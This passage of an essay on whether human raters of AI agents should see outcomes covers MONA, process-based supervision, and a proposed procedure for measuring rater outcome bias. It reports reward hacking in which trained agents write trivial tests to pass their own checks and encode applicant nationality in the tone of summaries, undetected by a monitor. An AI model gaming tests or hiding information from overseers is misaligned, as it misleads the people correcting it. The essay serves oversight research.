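*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on approval given in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. This method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each action only for its immediate effect and for an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing the consequences. The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

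They prove that such an agent has no incentive, when it acts, to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its present action. Their method therefore targets multi-step strategies for exploiting the reward, not single actions that merely look good.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on the researchers' tests. The agent trained with advance approval wrote better code but passed its own tests less often, so a rater who looked only at whether the code passed those tests would have preferred the agent that wrote worse code.

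Another experiment tested approval that depends on results. An agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and an English one as having very little disposable income. The agent trained with advance approval did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

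The researchers then had a frozen model, which did not learn during training, finish the task from each summary, and used its success as the new approval for that summary. The agent went back to encoding nationality in the tone. This is direct evidence that judging a step by a playout can reward manipulation, even when the agent being trained does not carry out the later steps. However, the approval was an automatic score, so the experiment doesn't show what a person would do after seeing both the summary and the result. A person might notice the odd change in tone, although the language model monitoring the summaries in the main experiment did not.

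### The dispute over hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to hindsight simulation. They describe flattery and false reassurance as single-step problems, and argue that solving these by other means will be safer for future superhuman systems than letting feedback depend on outcomes. They think today's systems probably don't need their method.

The objection applies only partly to the shopping chatbot. The chatbot cannot mislead the world model about the products, because the world model is never given the conversation. But the shopper reads the conversation, and her choice determines which result the evaluator sees. The chatbot can therefore still gain by steering her towards a purchase whose faults will not show up, as happened with the $950 dishwasher.

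Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Each has a counterpart in four-in-a-row:

| What the approval depends on | Counterpart in four-in-a-row |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task | Would this move help me to win from here? |
| The overseer's prediction of the action's value | Would it help the program to win from here? |
| A more powerful predictor | What does a stronger player expect? |
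| A simulation in which the overseer acts | The rater plays out the game herself |
| A simulation in which the agent acts | The program plays out the game |
| The real outcome | The program won this game |

They expect that the right choice in many cases is to use the overseer's own prediction of an action's value, which amounts to having raters judge the action without seeing its outcome. They base their ranking of the options mostly on argument. They tested only a few of the options and left a fuller comparison to later work.

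The main drawback of judging actions in advance is that people may reject ones they don't understand. In the second game of its match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players. They recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with advance approval would be unlikely to learn such a move.

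In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) thinks this drawback could be so severe that a powerful system would achieve nothing significant. He accepts that judging steps before anyone carries them out would solve the narrower problem of trainers unknowingly rewarding an agent for seizing power or resources. But he doubts that the people judging could recognise a useful step.

Suppose an AI system is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a supplier to ask what temperature it uses to temper its bolts. The proposal might be excellent, but an auditor would need to understand the whole design so far to know that. The system has learned only to seek her approval, so if a million other emails look equally reasonable and only this one helps, she has to be able to pick it out. At some point, checking a step would mean redoing much of the project.

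Proposals to gather information are even harder to judge. The system might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. Whether that is a good step depends on what information the system already has, which the auditor cannot see. If the auditor would approve the request whether or not the system was actually unsure, the system has no incentive to report its uncertainty honestly.

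Part of the aeroplane problem is simple to solve, because approval in advance requires hiding only the consequences of the step under review. The auditor can read everything that happened before that step, including the results of earlier ones. She still needs just as much time to absorb this context, and having it doesn't help with reasons that no person understands.

Nobody has tested Byrnes's prediction on a project that large, and he says it depends on his expectations about future AI. In a small grid world where the right approval was known, Farquhar and colleagues found that even very noisy approval could produce good behaviour if the agent's training also counted rewards a few steps ahead. But random noise is a mild test of Byrnes's concern, which is about auditors who systematically miss the point of a step. Liu and colleagues' comparison gives his view some support, since a language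 model trained on scores for each action's contribution did better when the judge had seen where the action led.

### What the choice depends on

Whether to show raters the result depends partly on whether the rater or the result is the better guide to the quality of the move. The most biased rater possible would mark every move good after a win and bad after a loss. If good and bad moves are equally common, and the move is decisive enough that the agent wins 90% of the time after a good one and 30% after a bad one, the marks will be right 80% of the time. If the figures are 52% and 48%, the marks will be right 52% of the time.

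A rater who is right only 60% of the time on her own would therefore mark decisive moves more accurately by following the result blindly, but one who is right 95% of the time would do worse. For moves that barely affect the result, even the weaker rater should trust her own opinion. Most raters would presumably combine the result with their own judgement, so showing it could help in more cases than it would if they followed it blindly, as long as they don't give it far too much weight.

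That comparison assumes the agent can't get a good result without doing the task well. In four-in-a-row, the agent can't fake a row of four, so manipulation is a minor concern, and the objection to showing the result is that it also depends on luck and the strength of the position. An agent that writes its own tests can fake success, so a rater should judge those tests before learning whether the code passed them. *VeriGate* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between rewards for outcomes, which are hard to exploit when the program that checks the answer is trustworthy, and models that score individual steps, which can be biased and exploited.

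It makes sense to show raters the result for the shopping chatbot, because the shopper cannot check its claims during the conversation and the product either has the feature or lacks it. Raters of the loan decisions are better off judging before they see the result, since the summary is short enough to inspect and judging by the result would reward the agent for using something it was not supposed to use.

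The hardest tasks are those where people can neither judge a step in advance nor trust the result. Farquhar and colleagues suggest shrinking each step until the overseer can evaluate it accurately, but this may fail if a step makes sense only as part of a long plan. The developer then has to decide how much performance to give up so that people can understand the agent's actions. In Go, a baffling move can only lose a game at worst, so there is little reason to avoid moves like Move 37. An agent that can send emails and spend money could do far more harm with an action nobody understands.

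## A rating procedure that measures and limits the effect

A developer who is unsure whether raters should see the result can collect ratings both ways. Each rater judges a move before learning how the game ended, then judges it again afterwards. The outcome can't have influenced the first rating, and comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much it influenced the second.

### Two ratings of one move

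For one move in four-in-a-row, the developer would do the following:

1. Cut the record just after the move, before the opponent replies, and remove anything else that gives the result away, such as the final score or a progress bar.
2. Ask the rater for one point in favour of the move and one against it, then for a mark of good or bad and how sure she is of it, from 50% to 100%.
3. Lock these answers so that she can't change them.
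4. Show her the rest of the game and the result.
5. Ask for a new mark and a new confidence without displaying the old ones, and ask what changed her mind, if anything did.
6. Store both sets of answers.

The mark and the confidence combine into a probability that the move was good. "Good, 70% sure" means 0.70, and "bad, 80% sure" means 0.20. The developer can then compare any change in this probability with the change Bayes' rule allows. Raters also need a definition of "good", such as "better than the program's usual play from that position".

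A rater who judges several moves from one game can learn the result by accident, because the record for move 12 shows what followed move 10. Taking one move from each game avoids this. If that discards too many moves, the rater can go through the game in order and lock each rating before seeing the next move. The developer has to leave out any move that completes a row of four, since it reveals the result. The developer can also ask raters to guess who won before revealing the result. If they guess correctly far more often than the positions justify, the records still contain a clue to the result.

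The rater's second answer may stay too close to her first, because she wants to seem consistent or because she adjusts too little from the number she already gave. Psychologists call this anchoring. To measure the effect of the result without it, the developer assigns some raters at random to a result-first group. They learn who won, study the same shortened record and rate the move, then see the remaining moves and rate it again. Both groups end up with the same information but receive it in a different order. With invented averages for moves from games that the program won:

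| Group | Rating before the later moves | Rating after the later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-first | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Result-first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Within the hidden-first group, the win and the later moves together seem to add only 3 percentage points. Before anyone sees the later moves, the groups differ by 11 points, and anchoring on an earlier rating can't have reduced that gap, because nobody had given an earlier rating.

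Sound inference can't explain the 7-point gap at the end, since everyone has the same evidence by then. The hidden-first raters may have stuck too closely to their earlier ratings, or the result-first raters may have interpreted the moves to fit the win. An independent standard of move quality would help decide between these explanations. If 64% of the moves turned out to be good, for example, the hidden-first group would have been closer on average.

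Some raters would change their minds after a second look even if they learned nothing new. A small control group that sees the same shortened record twice would show how often this happens.

The reasons in step 5 help the developer sort the changes. Anyone can check "I missed that G2 was open", while "it worked" describes the result rather than the move. But a rater who doesn't mention the result may still have relied on it, as most of Baron and Hershey's students did. A cautious developer might therefore train on the outcome-hidden ratings, and replace one with the later rating only after confirming the rater's reason for the change.

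### Standards that do not depend on one result

To tell whether knowing the result shifted the raters' judgements in the right direction, the developer needs to know how good at least a sample of the moves were.

A computer can solve a small game exactly, as Uiterwijk's solver did for four-in-a-row, but the result assumes perfect play by both sides. If the program could still force a win after playing A4, a solver would not count the move as a mistake, although it lowered this imperfect program's chances from 0.93 to 0.65. The solver also can't rank two moves that both keep a forced win, even if the program would usually go on to lose that forced win after one of them.

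Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored every decision that three language models made in five small games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker and a game on a two-by-two board. For each game they computed a strategy very close to an equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. An opponent who knew the strategy could exploit it for at most 0.013% of the game's largest payoff. They also calculated what a player should believe about the hidden cards or pieces at each decision, so they could tell a sound decision from a lucky one.

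Their standard has limits. A game can have several equilibria, and five of their eight measures depend on the one the computer found, so a move that departs from it is not necessarily a mistake. The calculated beliefs are also exactly right only if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, but one of the four opponents in the study bet every time.

For larger games, the developer can play the game out many times from the same position. This estimates the action value directly, including the effect of the program's usual errors. Moves that are closer in value need more playouts. In the position where blocking wins 40% of the time and playing elsewhere wins 10%, about 15 playouts of each move are enough for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Two early moves that win 52% and 48% of the time need about 1,250 each.

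Playouts are harder to use when some information was hidden from the agent. Suppose an agent folds a weak poker hand and its opponent turns out to have been bluffing. If the playouts use the opponent's actual cards, calling always wins, but this is little evidence that folding was a mistake, and a standard based on it would reward luck, as an outcome-biased rater does. To judge the decision, the developer has to redraw the opponent's cards for each playout, weighting each possible hand by how likely it was given what the agent had seen.

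Playouts are also difficult when a person is part of the task. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared agents by having each one continue 10 times from each of 162 situations in recorded interactions, then asking people whether it succeeded. Comparing continuations that start just before an action with ones that start just after it would give an estimate of that action's advantage, though a rough one with only 10 of each. In training, the researchers replayed the recorded person's instructions, so an agent that asked a clarifying question got no answer. They also point out that resetting the scene after a robot has moved things can be difficult or tedious.

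A test that takes less work is to replay the task without the action. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household and shopping tasks. It removes a step from a successful run, along with any later steps that this makes impossible, and carries out the rest. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant. In the earlier example of the heated mug, removing the step that put the cold mug in the cabinet makes it impossible to take the mug out again, so both steps go. The remaining steps should still leave a hot mug in the cabinet, so the whole detour would count as redundant.

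A failed replay, however, doesn't prove that the step was needed. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom for no reason, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. Removing only the return trip makes the task fail, although the agent needed neither trip. The test also works only for successful runs and for steps that change the environment. Looking around doesn't, so the researchers label all such steps necessary by default. The test can't be used for four-in-a-row either, because a player may not skip a turn and the opponent would have replied differently.

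### How many ratings the comparison needs

The most important comparison is between the hidden-first and result-first groups' initial ratings. Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small. If the ratings vary between people and moves with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that is a difference of 5 points. The usual formula for the number of independent ratings in each group is

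n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.960. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.842. With d = 0.2, the formula gives about 393 ratings per group.

Ratings from the same person are not independent, because some people are more generous than others. If each person gives m ratings and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to multiply n by

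1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. The developer then needs about 1,140 ratings per group, or 57 people. The number of people depends heavily on the correlation, and asking each of them for more ratings soon stops helping:

| Ratings per person | Correlation | Ratings per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 393 | 393 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,140 | 57 |
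| 40 | 0.1 | 1,926 | 49 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2,633 | 132 |

With a correlation of 0.1, no number of ratings per person would bring the requirement below 40 people per group.

These figures are for one comparison, using either won games or lost games. Analysing the two together could cancel out the effect. If each person rates 10 moves from won games and 10 from lost games, and the developer analyses the two sets of moves separately, each group needs 75 people.

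Measuring bias requires more people than measuring the total effect of the result. Suppose a win raises ratings by 5 points, and 2 of those points reflect sound inference. The remaining 3 points equal 0.12 standard deviations. To detect them, each group needs about 1,090 independent ratings, or nearly 160 people giving 20 ratings each. These figures assume the developer knows exactly how much of the increase is sound.

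If each person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, only about 118 independent pairs are needed to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations. But anchoring makes the correlation higher and the change smaller, so comparing the two ratings can seem precise and still underestimate the effect.

The formula also doesn't account for which moves are chosen. A set of twenty moves may happen to be unusually obvious or obscure, and recruiting more people to rate the same twenty wouldn't correct that. It is better to draw moves from many games and give different raters different selections.

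### Similar procedures in medicine, forensics and management

Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on ratings of an agent's moves, but researchers in other fields have tested parts of it.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and divided the versions at random into two sets. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The question mattered in practice because a long-running study of anaesthesia insurance claims relied on independent reviewers to identify substandard care, as APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity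 Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains.

These reviewers were experts in the work they were judging, so expertise alone doesn't remove the effect. But every reviewer knew that an injury had occurred, so we can't tell from the study how they would have rated the care without knowing the outcome.

A more recent study of 191 doctors, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* (2024), included versions with no outcome. In three of its four cases, doctors rated the care lower when they read of a bad outcome than when they read of a good one or none at all (p < 0.01). If raters of moves behave similarly, hiding the result will matter most in lost games. In the fourth case, which the researchers designed to show excellent care, the outcome made no detectable difference (p = 0.80). Doctors may be confident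 about excellent care, or the ratings may just have been near the top of the scale already.

Forensic scientists have a procedure with the same order of steps. *Sequential unmasking* (Krane et al., 2008) proposed that a DNA analyst interpret the crime-scene sample and record the interpretation before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. A later version, linear sequential unmasking, allows the analyst to revise that interpretation afterwards, but only within limits and with a record of each change. These restrictions resemble the locked first rating in step 3.

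The usual evidence for such precautions comes from an experiment that tested the effect of context, not the procedure itself. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 analysts the DNA evidence from a real criminal case without the background information. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and 4 found the evidence inconclusive. Knowledge of the case may have swayed the original analysts, but their laboratory may also have used different rules for interpreting mixtures. A control group that received the background information would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

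Hiding the result limits its effect only on the first rating. Structured recall, in which raters list the good and bad behaviour they remember before giving a rating, may limit the effect on the second. *Reducing the Effects of Performance Expectations on Behavioral Ratings* (Baltes and Parker, 2000) found that it reduced the influence of what raters had heard about a group's performance. *Does a structured free recall intervention reduce the effect of stereotypes* (Baltes, Bauer and Frensch, 2007) found that it also counteracted the effect of negative stereotypes on evaluations of Black managers.

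The structure seems essential. Baltes (1996), in *Removing performance cue effects in evaluative ratings*, reported that simply asking people to recall what they had seen did not help. People remembered more behaviour that matched the news they had heard, good or bad, but this slant did not explain the effect of the news on their ratings. A rater who knows that the program won could likewise fill a blank box with the move's merits. Step 2 guards against this by asking for a point for the move and a point against it, and the developer could ask again before the second rating, although a more balanced list may not make the rating less biased. Structured recall may also help less with moves, because these studies concerned memory and a rater can keep the board in view. For the same reason, there may be less benefit from the training that Martell and Evans (2005) tested on 224 people in *Source-monitoring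 training*. That training aimed to make raters check where their memories of a group's behaviour had come from.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for the two ratings. At least two annotators judged each of 106 recorded runs by AI agents that use web browsers. After practising on 10 runs with known answers, the annotators judged whether each run had achieved its goal and how well the agent had carried it out. They then saw an automatic verifier's verdicts and said whether they agreed.

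Annotators changed about 17% of their judgements of whether the agent had succeeded. Of these 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. They also changed 25 judgements of how well the agent had worked, mostly in the same direction. Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, and an annotator trusted its answer because it had set the right filters. The verifier's explanation cited a cheaper car that was still visible in the results.

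It is harder to tell how many of the other changes were improvements. The annotators' agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but their agreement with each other went from 0.57 to 0.53. To tell whether the annotators were correcting mistakes or deferring to the verifier, the researchers would have needed an independent standard or some deliberately false verdicts. They would also have needed annotators who saw the verdict first, to find out how much the earlier judgements anchored the later ones. The experiment hid the verifier's verdict at first, but it didn't hide the outcome, because the annotators could read each run to its end from the start.

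### Current practice and what the procedure would cost

Developers already collect many human judgements of agents, but usually in ways that make it impossible to measure afterwards how knowing the outcome affected those judgements.

The five million marks in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* came from raters who could move backwards and forwards through a recording. This is quick and lets them find the moments that matter. But nobody recorded what a rater had seen when she made each mark, and with an average of 1.2 raters per recording, few marks can be compared with a second rater's. The software could at least log the latest moment she had watched before each mark. Better still, it could stop some randomly chosen recordings from playing past the moment she is judging.

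In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read each of 1,019 records of agents using computers and phones, including every screenshot up to the end. They scored the runs they judged successful on efficiency and on how well the actions matched the task, and chose the types of error that had caused the failures. Requiring a diagnosis makes annotators look for evidence, but successful runs get no error labels and failed runs get no efficiency score, so the data cannot show whether annotators judge the same step more harshly after a failure. *OSReward* does guard against one kind of luck by counting a correct answer as a failure if the agent never verified it. It could go further by asking annotators to score every run and label its errors before they see how it ended.

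Hamid and colleagues' study came closer to the first half of the procedure. Participants wrote down the flaws in each four-in-a-row move while the game was still running, so their comments can't have depended on the result. The study lacks a second set of comments from after the game, which would show what the result changed.

Rosset and colleagues built a verifier that scores execution and result separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass gets full marks for execution, even though the user gets nothing. The verifier also avoids punishing one mistake twice. One agent had to report the net worth of the pop singer with the longest surname in two bands, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The model that writes the scoring criteria is given only the task,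 because an earlier version that wrote and applied the criteria together tended to choose criteria the agent had already met.

All of these precautions would help human raters too. But rating execution in a separate column doesn't stop the result from influencing that rating, since the rater has usually seen the result as well. Execution also seems harder to judge than success. Before the annotators saw the verifier's verdict, their agreement was 0.45 for execution and 0.57 for success.

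The full procedure would not take very long for a simple game. Two groups of 57 people giving 20 ratings each would produce 2,280 ratings. If judging a position takes two minutes and the second rating takes one more, the work comes to 114 hours, plus the computing time for the playouts. Long records take far longer. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on their 1,019 runs, or roughly 15 minutes for each reading by one annotator, ignoring time spent on reviews and discarded runs. At that rate, 2,280 readings would take 570 hours.

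A developer doesn't have to run this comparison for every rating. In a project that collects 50,000 ratings, the comparison's 2,280 would be less than 5% of the total, and the rest could come from raters who see only the shortened record and answer once. The developer would need to repeat the comparison whenever the agent, the task or the wording of the question changed much, since each of these can change how much the result influences raters.
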